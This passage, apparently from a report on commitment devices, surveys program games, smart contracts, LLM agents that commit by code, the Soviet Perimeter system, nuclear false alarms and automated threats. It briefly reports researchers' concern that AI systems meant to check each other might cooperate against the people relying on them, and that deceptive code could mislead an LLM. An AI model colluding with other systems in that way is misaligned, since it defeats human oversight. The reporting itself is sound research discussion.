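*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes programs that renegotiate. Each program begins with its ordinary demands. If these clash and the other program can also renegotiate, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had fully conceded, which in chicken would mean a payoff of at least −1. But a driver who could count on that payoff would lose nothing by going straight, so it matters that the original demands do not depend on whether the other program renegotiates.

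The players also need to make these arrangements in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI developers or their systems may accidentally rule out such arrangements, for example by committing to a bargaining position first. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that require less inspection in advance because the other side can check them afterwards from how the game was played, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon.

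### Smart contracts

Some conditional commitments already run automatically as smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can easily change or stop the program. Suppose Anna and Ben each pay a deposit of 2 into a contract that keeps the deposit of anyone who goes straight. If only one of them pays, the contract refunds that deposit before the game starts. Once both have paid, going straight against a driver who swerves gives 1 − 2 = −1, while swerving gives 0. Each driver now does better by swerving whatever the other does, so both swerve and get their deposits back.

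The contract cannot force the drivers to join, and a driver who expects to win without it has no reason to. It also cannot detect who swerved, so somebody has to report it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a commitment can be credible and still fail because its inputs do not match reality.

A player can also use a smart contract to take advantage of others. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021), a contract removes some of its owner's options from the game. If only one player has a contract, that player becomes the Stackelberg leader, like a driver who has visibly thrown away her steering wheel. If both have contracts, the one who commits first can make her actions depend on what the other commits to.

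Committing first to a conditional contract can bring a large advantage. Suppose Anna and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Anna's contract cooperates 34 percent of the time if Ben's contract binds him to cooperate, and otherwise always defects. Ben averages 1.02 if he commits to cooperate and gets 1 if he defects, so he commits to cooperate, and Anna averages 4.32. Both do better than under mutual defection, but Anna takes almost the entire gain. If Ben had committed first, he could have done the same to her.

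*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) applies this to vendors who sell the same popsicles. Competition would normally keep the price down. But the first vendor can commit to undercutting any rival who does not commit to charging even more, and then sell at the highest price the buyer will pay. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) treats such contracts as a security problem. A market that works well when analysed on its own may stop working once a participant can attach a commitment to it.

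The people who operate the blockchain can profit too. Sun and colleagues explain that whoever decides the order of transactions can see pending ones, simulate the results, and insert a transaction just before or after someone else's. Such insertions are a main source of "maximal extractable value", the profit that these intermediaries make from other people's commitments. A user may therefore lose money to someone who read the contract's code first, even though the contract does what its code specifies.

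Enforcement also has limits. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 producing one made even a language model as small as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times more slowly. Most systems instead watch for cheating and penalise it, which works poorly when cheating once earns more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from such an imbalance.

### AI agents that commit by code

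Until recently, researchers studied program equilibrium almost entirely with short programs written by hand for the purpose. Modern AI systems are usually neural networks, and one network cannot learn much by reading the millions of numbers inside another. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore have language models write their strategies as ordinary code. Each model reads its opponent's code, then writes, tests and revises a response. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents have to gather food together.

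In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs to repeated games in which each program receives the other's code. The models wrote programs that analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Unlike the matching program, a language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing. But its reading of the code isn't a proof, so an opponent may be able to mislead it with code that only looks cooperative.

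In a system designed by Zhu and colleagues, each learning agent proposes its next action, sees the other proposals, and then decides whether to commit, so no agent needs to read another's code. The proposals bind only if every agent commits, and otherwise everyone acts freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, agents trained this way earned higher rewards than agents trained by several other methods.

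In practice, programs rarely have full access to an opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information, such as which family of models the opponent belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and made cooperative programs more likely to spread in a population where successful programs multiply. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against the people relying on them.

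Transparency can also help an aggressive player. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that readable code might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. Ben could read in Anna's code that she will never swerve, just as he could read that she will swerve for a cooperative program.

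Reading a program's code is useful only if the machine is running that code. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses processors with a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Running a language model in the sealed area slows it by no more than about 7 percent on some recent chips. However, researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or memory use.

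Such hardware would also let an AI agent commit to forgetting. A seller of secret information cannot show it to a buyer before the sale, because the buyer would then have no reason to pay. If the buyer's agent can inspect the secret and provably erase it unless they agree on a price, the sale can go ahead. Schlegel and Sun suggest that forgetting might also shorten negotiations, because an agent that has erased all past offers cannot use them to build a reputation for stubbornness. The commitment holds only if the agent has not kept a copy elsewhere.

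## Automatic retaliation in nuclear forces

Governments have more reason to automate nuclear retaliation than any other threat. A country whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying the attacker's, so the attacker may doubt that anyone would order retaliation. The attacker may also hope to kill everyone with the authority to order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to guard against that second possibility. It is the closest any government is known to have come to automatic nuclear retaliation.

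### How Perimeter worked

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces Perimeter to Soviet fears of a decapitating strike, an attack on the political leadership and central command posts that would leave nobody to order a response. The system entered service in the mid-1980s and worked in five stages.

1. In a crisis, senior leaders switched it on, which gave permission in advance for a launch.
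2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the readings indicated an attack, the system tested its communication links with the leadership. If a link still worked, it did nothing more.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a bunker deep underground.
5. If those officers decided to launch, they fired command rockets. These were modified missiles that transmitted the launch order to ordinary nuclear missiles in their silos.

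ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes the first four stages and names Valery Yarynich as one of the system's builders. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes the command rockets.

Each condition guards against a different mistake. The system is off in peacetime, so a stray sensor reading has no effect. A radar error cannot trigger it, because it requires explosions. The decision stays with the leaders as long as they are alive and in contact.

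Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, writes that it "automated retaliation". RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, says it never gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war.

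These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. RAND's description is accurate even if officers make the final decision, because a few officers in a bunker are not the national leadership. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners also considered and rejected a version in which a computer alone would order the launch.

It remains uncertain how freely the officers could have refused. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, notes that the decision would have fallen to someone many ranks below a senior commander. He would have known that his superiors had already given permission, that the sensors had detected nuclear explosions and that nobody was answering. Like Odysseus's crew, he would have had little to decide and nobody to consult. Blair was uneasy that the system was so automated and left launch orders to so few people. The National Security Archive notes that only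 Russian declassification can clarify how Perimeter developed.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

A commitment influences an opponent only if he knows about it, yet the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Blair described it publicly in the early 1990s, and a Wired article by Nicholas Thompson brought it to a wide audience in September 2009. An American president in 1985 who had never heard of Perimeter might have believed that a decapitating strike would work. The system could not have deterred him from ordering one, even though it could have retaliated afterward.

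In his article, Thompson suggested that Perimeter had another purpose, to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who is warned of incoming missiles and thinks he may be dead in ten minutes is under pressure to launch at once. If he can switch on Perimeter instead, he can wait to see whether the warning is real, because retaliation will follow even if he dies. This purpose is closer to Odysseus's problem than to chicken, and the system would serve it even if the Americans never found out.

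It is also unclear what Perimeter does today. In November 2018, a Russian news agency reported that the system had been modernised and cited General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces (translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*). Warrior Maven comments that Yesin did not make clear what he meant by "improved", or even by "functioning". No public evidence confirms the claim in some media reports that Perimeter now uses AI.

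### Predelegation and launch on warning

The United States faced the same danger of decapitation and relied on people to deal with it. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* defines predelegation as giving lower-level commanders authority to use special weapons under carefully prescribed conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. According to Blair, the Soviet Union rejected predelegation because it was unacceptable in a political culture of control from the top.

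Perimeter can be seen as predelegation with a machine controlling when it takes effect. American commanders with predelegated authority held it in advance and had to judge for themselves whether the conditions for using it had arisen. A Soviet bunker officer received authority only after the leaders had switched the system on, the sensors had registered explosions and the communication links had failed. The machine therefore guarded against a disobedient officer as well as the enemy. Neither arrangement committed anyone to retaliate, because a person could still decline.

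Launch on warning deals with a different danger, the destruction of missiles in their silos. A government that adopts it is prepared to fire its missiles after satellites and radars indicate an attack, but before the enemy's warheads land. American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack by land-based missiles. Once officers had assessed the warning and reached the president, he would have had perhaps three to seven minutes to decide.

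Under launch on warning, a person still gives the order but has almost no time to decide. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that safeguards, including waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way, weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans added an option to launch under attack.

Blair also writes that the Soviet Union copied launch on warning from the United States. Other specialists think Soviet forces planned instead to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. On their account, a warning could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command that prepared the missiles, which would not have been launched without nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they are right, the Soviet Union, despite its more automatic machinery, was less exposed than the United States to errors in its warning system.

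### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

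Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, described in his memoirs how a false alarm of a missile attack reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide phoned at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

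The analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructs the June alarms almost minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). To check the circuits, NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes its duty controller had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

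NORAD gave the all-clear after three minutes because none of its sensors had detected anything, but the alert continued for another half hour. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Officers at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. When the fault recurred on 6 June, Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again. It kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the officers' conference had ended, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

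After these incidents, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that there might be more false alerts, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible action. Podvig is less reassured, because operators gave great weight to a screen of random numbers and worked through their checklists even though they could see sensor data that showed no attack. No checklist let them say that the machine was behaving strangely and they didn't trust it. People prevented anything irreversible in June 1980, but for half an hour some of them behaved much as a simple program would have.

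In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system's designers had taken pride in leaving the assessment to computers, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that his decision may have prevented an all-out war. That may overstate his role, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for explosions before retaliating.

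In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but the message had not reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, opened the briefcase that would have let him authorise a launch. Officers tracked the rocket until they saw that it was not heading for Russia, and Yeltsin gave no order. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

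A machine that fired on warning alone might have started a war in 1979, 1980 or 1983. Perimeter would not have, because no bomb had exploded. These episodes are therefore strong evidence against automating launch on warning, but weaker evidence against automating retaliation after an attack has begun. But RAND lists three ways an accidental nuclear war might begin, which are a false alarm in an early-warning system, the escalation of a conventional war near Russia, and a false indication from Perimeter. A single terrorist bomb in Moscow, for instance, could explode and cut communications at the same time.

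### When automation would pay

An automatic retaliation system can make an attack less likely but a mistaken launch more likely. If the two would be equally disastrous, the system is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of | People decide | Machine decides |
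|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Mistaken launch | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Either disaster | 0.11% | 0.15% |

In this example, the machine halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of at least one disaster over fifty years from 5.4 to 7.2 percent.

Automating retaliation can at most reduce the chance of an attack to zero. If a human-controlled deterrent already keeps the yearly chance of attack at one in a thousand, even a machine that deterred the enemy perfectly would be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by less than one in a thousand. Automation therefore offers the most to a country whose existing deterrent is weak.

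The machine would also have to be extremely good at recognising false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are two serious ones a year. For the machine in the table to be worth having, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch would have to stay below 0.06 percent, so it could respond wrongly to no more than about one false alarm in 3,300. It would take more than 1,600 years for that many to occur. Engineers can simulate alarms, but nobody had thought to simulate the failures of 1979 and 1980.

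The risks are also concentrated in crises, so yearly averages understate the danger at those times. Leaders would switch on a system like Perimeter only when they already feared an attack, when enemy forces would be on the move and communications might be failing. Human judgement also suffers in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the American false alarms could have had worse outcomes if tensions with Moscow had been higher or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. The machine should therefore be compared with a frightened person who has a few minutes to decide, though neither has a long record to judge by.

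### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States should build an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had decided on in advance. Their case was mainly about time. The existing command system dated from an era when missiles would come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left the president some time to react. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI had since shortened that time, which they called "attack-time compression" (summarised in Field, 2019, *Strangelove redux*).

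Their argument assumes that a president would want to retaliate but might be dead, or still on the telephone, when the warheads arrived. Because it doesn't depend on him losing his nerve, it is closer to the case for the Phalanx gun than to the case for throwing away a steering wheel. The two cases overlap because an enemy who expects the president to run out of time will also doubt the threat to retaliate.

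Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?*, insisting that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". The most direct objection to the proposal is that a country can solve the problem of time without automating the decision. Missiles on submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a president or a successor could order retaliation hours later, once they knew what had happened. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) similarly recommend making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, which they think would reduce the temptation to automate.

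Schwartz and Horowitz also describe how an automatic system could go wrong. Its software can malfunction, and a hostile state or group could hack it to start a war between two of its enemies. A system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than Perimeter, which follows fixed rules. People also tend to trust computers too much, so the people overseeing the system might not notice an error in time.

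Lowther and McGiffin restated their case five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They pointed to China's rapidly growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's missile programme. They wrote that nobody knows whether the existing system would allow a president to make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate. These developments may make an attack more likely, but more missiles in more countries would probably also make false alarms harder to recognise.

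### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling proposed a way to threaten a disaster without committing to it. A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one by accident, and leave the opponent to decide whether to accept the risk. He called this the "threat that leaves something to chance", and it underlies brinkmanship. Schwartz and Horowitz repeat his example of two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both.

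In chicken, suppose Anna drives towards Ben knowing that her steering may jam. If it jams, they crash; otherwise, she loses her nerve at the last moment and swerves. As with the autopilot whose off switch might fail, Ben should swerve once the chance of a jam is above 2/11, or about 18 percent, so Anna can make him yield without making a crash certain.

This kind of threat also hurts Anna less if it fails. With a 20 percent chance of a jam, she averages −2.8 if Ben goes straight anyway, compared with −10 if she has thrown away the wheel. Throwing away the wheel is better than giving way only if the chance that Ben goes straight is below about 18 percent, while the unreliable steering is better than giving way even if that chance is 50 percent.

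If a crash has a payoff of −1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. Even a slight risk of nuclear war can therefore deter, which removes much of the need for a machine that makes retaliation certain.

The threshold also depends on how much the opponent would lose by swerving. If Ben would lose 3 instead of 1, he would hold out until the risk passed 36 percent. Anna may not know how much Ben would lose. Two governments with the same uncertainty about each other can keep raising the risk to find out which of them will tolerate more.

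Such a contest may go further than either side intended, because risks already survived don't affect the decision to continue. Suppose the danger comes in rounds, each with a 4 percent chance of a crash. Over five rounds, the chance of a crash is more than 18 percent, which Ben would have refused to face all at once. But in any single round, he does better to hold out a little longer if he thinks there is at least a 15 percent chance that Anna is about to give in, and she may be reasoning the same way about him.

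Automation could be used to create a risk of war as well as to guarantee retaliation. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, discusses what Schelling called a "little black box", a device that might start a war on any given day until the opponent complies. The more automatic the device is, the less the opponent can gain by testing its owner's nerve. Johnson adds that backing down might be less humiliating, since the opponent would be yielding to a danger neither leader controls rather than to a rival's will. But if the owner can't turn the device off, the risk continues even while the opponent is deciding to yield.

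Johnson concludes that in wars fought with AI, the dangers of leaving something to chance would outweigh any bargaining benefit. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, and faster systems would leave them less time to send and interpret signals. He acknowledges that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on how nuclear escalation works.

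### How far governments tie their hands

Reiter examined how nuclear-armed governments have behaved since 1945 and found that they avoid automating their commitments. If commitments tend towards automation, we would expect the opposite, since these governments have had more reason than anyone to make terrible threats believable. Reiter looked at five methods of self-binding that Schelling and others had described: brinkmanship, alliance treaties, small "tripwire" forces abroad, leaders who are or seem mad, and automatic commitments. He found that states either don't use these methods or use them in ways that let them back out.

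Reiter's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* concludes that no state has given a computer the ability to go to war independently of human decisions, and that Perimeter is no exception. Reiter also finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 includes language flexible enough for members to stay out of a war without violating it, and that states have not used small contingents abroad to bind themselves to fight.

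Reiter's explanation is that governments fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they fear being doubted. To make a commitment more believable, they prefer to sink costs, which means taking expensive steps beforehand that leave them free to choose later. He thinks governments avoid some methods of tying their hands because those methods would work and would leave them no way out.

This evidence counts heavily against the simple prediction that people will hand threats over to machines, but it is less decisive about partial automation. The Soviet Union automated the steps before its bunker officers' decision, and American presidents gave some control to their commanders. Both gave up control over who would decide, which protected them against a strike that killed their leaders, but they left a person free to refuse. Reiter accepts that states sometimes bind themselves in narrow circumstances,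 though as little as they can.

His claims about brinkmanship are more contestable. He argues that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war, that such wars almost never happen, and that the Cuban missile crisis was much less dangerous than people commonly believe. But leaders can run a risk without knowing it. During that crisis, American crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The fact that no war followed is also weak evidence that the risk was low, because a crisis with a one-in-twenty chance of war would usually end without one.

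### Promises to keep people in control

Recent official statements have mostly promised human control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, although several nuclear-armed states opposed it.

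None of these measures is a strong commitment in Schelling's sense. A government can break a joint statement without penalty, Congress can repeal a law, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. A promise not to automate is also as hard to verify as a claim to have automated. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They recommended a legally binding agreement that would include more nuclear powers, but admitted that it might be impossible to verify.

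The statements are still informative, because a government that hoped to gain from automating its threats would announce it, just as a driver who throws away her steering wheel wants everyone to see it. These governments have instead said that they keep control. They seem to expect that a reputation for control is worth more to them than the credibility automation would add to their threats.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia, is a partial exception. On 31 July 2025, during an exchange of insults with President Trump, he posted a reminder of how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to appropriate regions. Medvedev used Perimeter's reputation to frighten people, but he did not say that anyone had switched the system on or what would trigger it. He therefore gave Trump no particular act to avoid, as the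 kind of precise conditional threat that Schelling thought a machine could support would have done.

Schwartz and Horowitz believe that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but they describe situations in which one might. A government might fear decapitation by a stronger nuclear power, or expect AI to make conventional war so fast that it could lose before its leaders had time to react. A government that was already losing might also gamble on an automatic threat to stop its enemies from intervening. It could claim to have such a system without building one. Its opponent would then have to decide how much to believe, and their survey experiment suggests that even partial belief may have some effect.

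Requiring a person to give the order also leaves much of what shapes that person's decision uncontrolled. In *Computer says, "war"* (2026), Erskine and Miller argue that AI will increasingly inform decisions about whether to go to war, even where people have the final say. They expect leaders to defer to a system that merely imitates careful judgement. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced a false warning that sent bomber crews to their planes, but NORAD could refute it with its own sensor data. Podvig asks what would happen if the warning came from a sophisticated AI and the officers at NORAD did not know how it had reached its assessment. A president with five minutes to act would still have the authority to decide, but would have few grounds for rejecting the machine's recommendation.

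## How people and AI models behave around automated players

If the argument for automation is right, people should yield more readily to a machine than to a person who makes the same threat. No government has publicly announced an automatic nuclear threat that would test this, so Schwartz and Horowitz presented a hypothetical one to the British public and members of Parliament.

### An automatic threat against Britain

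In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Every respondent first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses that line. Putin keeps the final decision in one form of this threat, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft.

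Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 members of the public, and about half read each form of the nuclear threat. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people. Because a real system might have an override, they left out a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 MPs, who each read both forms in random order.

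In the first study, automation raised the public's average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by 12.3 percentage points. When a machine would decide, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide. In the second study, people again found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

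The MPs reacted differently. The table shows their average answers.

| | Vague warning | Putin decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO holds back | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automatic threat no more believable than the non-automatic one, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine would decide. If automation had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about one sample in 100. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points, and one at least that large would appear by chance in about one sample in 25. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample included only 117 MPs.

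Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs would back down from an automated threat they found no more believable than a human one. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can reason with a computer, and some may have preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented machine.

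If the second explanation is right, automation would be useful even when it doesn't make a threat more credible. In chicken, a driver who would lose 1 by swerving should give way once the risk of a crash passes about 18 percent. If a good excuse reduces that loss to 0.5, he should give way at about 14 percent.

A threat also works only if giving way makes the target safer, and automation did not increase that benefit. When Putin would decide, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 percent if it held back, a difference of about 12 points. When the machine would decide, holding back lowered the risk by about 11 points. In the first public study, automation raised the expected risk of a mistaken launch by over 13 points, slightly more than it raised the expected risk of a deliberate one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may encourage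 the target to back down, but that makes sense only if the target believes backing down will reduce the danger, for example because Russia would then switch the system off.

Nuclear threats also provoked a backlash. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, raised support for much higher defence spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. The backlash was not measurably greater for the automatic threat than for the threat that Putin controlled. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is partly because any explicit nuclear threat produced opinions so strong that they could hardly become stronger. They add that a leader might benefit from such a threat during the crisis but be worse off years later, when the other side's new weapons arrive.

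The experiments did not test the hardest part of making an automatic threat, which is convincing the other side that the machine exists. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automatic version, that the system was on. The results therefore indicate how people might respond to a machine they fully believe in. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat.

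### When machines replace the soldiers at risk

Automation can also weaken a commitment by removing the people whose possible deaths made it believable. Governments sometimes station a small "tripwire" force near an opponent. The force could not win a battle, but the deaths of its soldiers would create public pressure at home for a full-scale war. The loss of drones is unlikely to create the same pressure.

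*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) analyses how cheap autonomous weapons change threats between states. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is above zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is the cost of the war. If *p* is 0.6, *v* is 50 and the war costs 40, the state would lose 10 on average by fighting, so its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 20, it would gain 10 on average, so it can credibly threaten war without binding itself.

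This applies mainly to a strong state facing a weak one. An opponent of similar strength can still bomb the other's cities, so war would remain destructive even if few soldiers fought in it. Sterbenz and Trager expect that states facing such opponents will still need costly signals such as tripwire forces. They also expect states to stop using some of these signals in disputes with weaker states, because sending soldiers will seem far too expensive compared with sending machines. A government could in principle show its resolve by burning money instead, but they point out that no leader has ever been willing to do that.

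### Cars that always stop

Self-driving cars are a more familiar kind of automated player, and their designers have mostly committed them to giving way. Adam Millard-Ball worked out the consequences in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) by treating an encounter at a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian who wants to cross and a driver who does not want to stop.

Human drivers often win this game because a collision is much worse for the pedestrian than for the driver. If her payoff from being hit is −1,000, she should wait on the kerb unless she is more than 99.9 percent sure that the car will stop. Most drivers would stop if they saw her, but one in a thousand may be drunk or looking at a phone, which is enough to keep her waiting.

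An autonomous car that reliably detects pedestrians and brakes removes their doubt about whether it will stop. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity around such cars. City centres might then become better places to walk, but passengers might avoid cars that anyone could bring to a halt. Human drivers would keep an advantage because pedestrians couldn't be sure they would stop.

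Braking distance limits this impunity. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 14 metres to brake, so it will still hit someone who steps out in front of it at the last moment. In Schelling's terms, the pedestrian has to act while the car still has the last clear chance to avoid a collision.

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, studied the approach to a crossing as well as the final decision. In their model, sequential chicken, two road users move towards the same point, repeatedly choosing to go fast or slowly. Both want to save time and avoid a collision, and each can judge the other's intentions only from its position. The researchers found that the best strategies for both sides must then include some chance of letting a collision happen. If a car's strategy ruled out a collision, the other road user would never have a reason to slow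 down.

No manufacturer could openly program a car to hit people occasionally, but a smaller penalty could deter pedestrians just as well if it were more likely. In the standard game, a pedestrian who steps in front of a car that always stops gets 1, and one who waits for it to stop on its own gets 0. A penalty worth 20 would deter her if she expected it more than one time in twenty. The car would still always stop, but it could, for instance, record her and report her to the police where crossing there is illegal.

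Companies can also make their cars less accommodating. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo had begun to drive more like human taxi drivers. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the cars were becoming "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction that very cautious cars would be at a disadvantage, but it is only weak evidence, because a company might also make its cars bolder to please impatient passengers or avoid blocking traffic. A more assertive car may still brake for anyone in its path.

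The change shows how easily an owner can revise a machine's commitment. New software altered how the car interacted with everyone around it, while the steering and brakes stayed the same. A pedestrian cannot see which version a car is running, so she has to learn from experience, and if she relies on the old caution she may be taking a bigger risk than she realises. She can still rely on Waymo's incentive to avoid injuring her, because an injury would harm the company badly whichever version the car was running.

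### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Pedestrians might exploit a cautious car just because they can predict its behaviour. Experiments suggest that some people are also more willing to exploit a machine than a person when they expect both to behave the same way.

*Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played simple games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they cooperated less with it and felt less guilty about taking advantage of it.

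In chicken, a driver's best choice depends only on how likely the other is to swerve, so expectations alone cannot explain such a difference. Someone who thinks a person and a machine are equally likely to swerve, but goes straight only against the machine, must be holding back with the person for another reason, such as fairness or guilt. The experiments also included the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating and nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. People did not treat the AI noticeably worse in that game, which suggests that in chicken they were taking advantage of it rather than expressing a general dislike of machines.

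The effect may depend on culture. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found that participants in the United States exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while participants in Japan treated the two similarly. The games were also brief and played between strangers for small sums. A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi can see the passenger she is delaying, which may restrain her.

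These findings are mildly encouraging for an owner who wants to use a machine to make threats, since people seem to respond to what a machine will do without much regard for its feelings. They are also a warning to an owner who wants a considerate machine, which will need some way to refuse if people reciprocate its kindness less.

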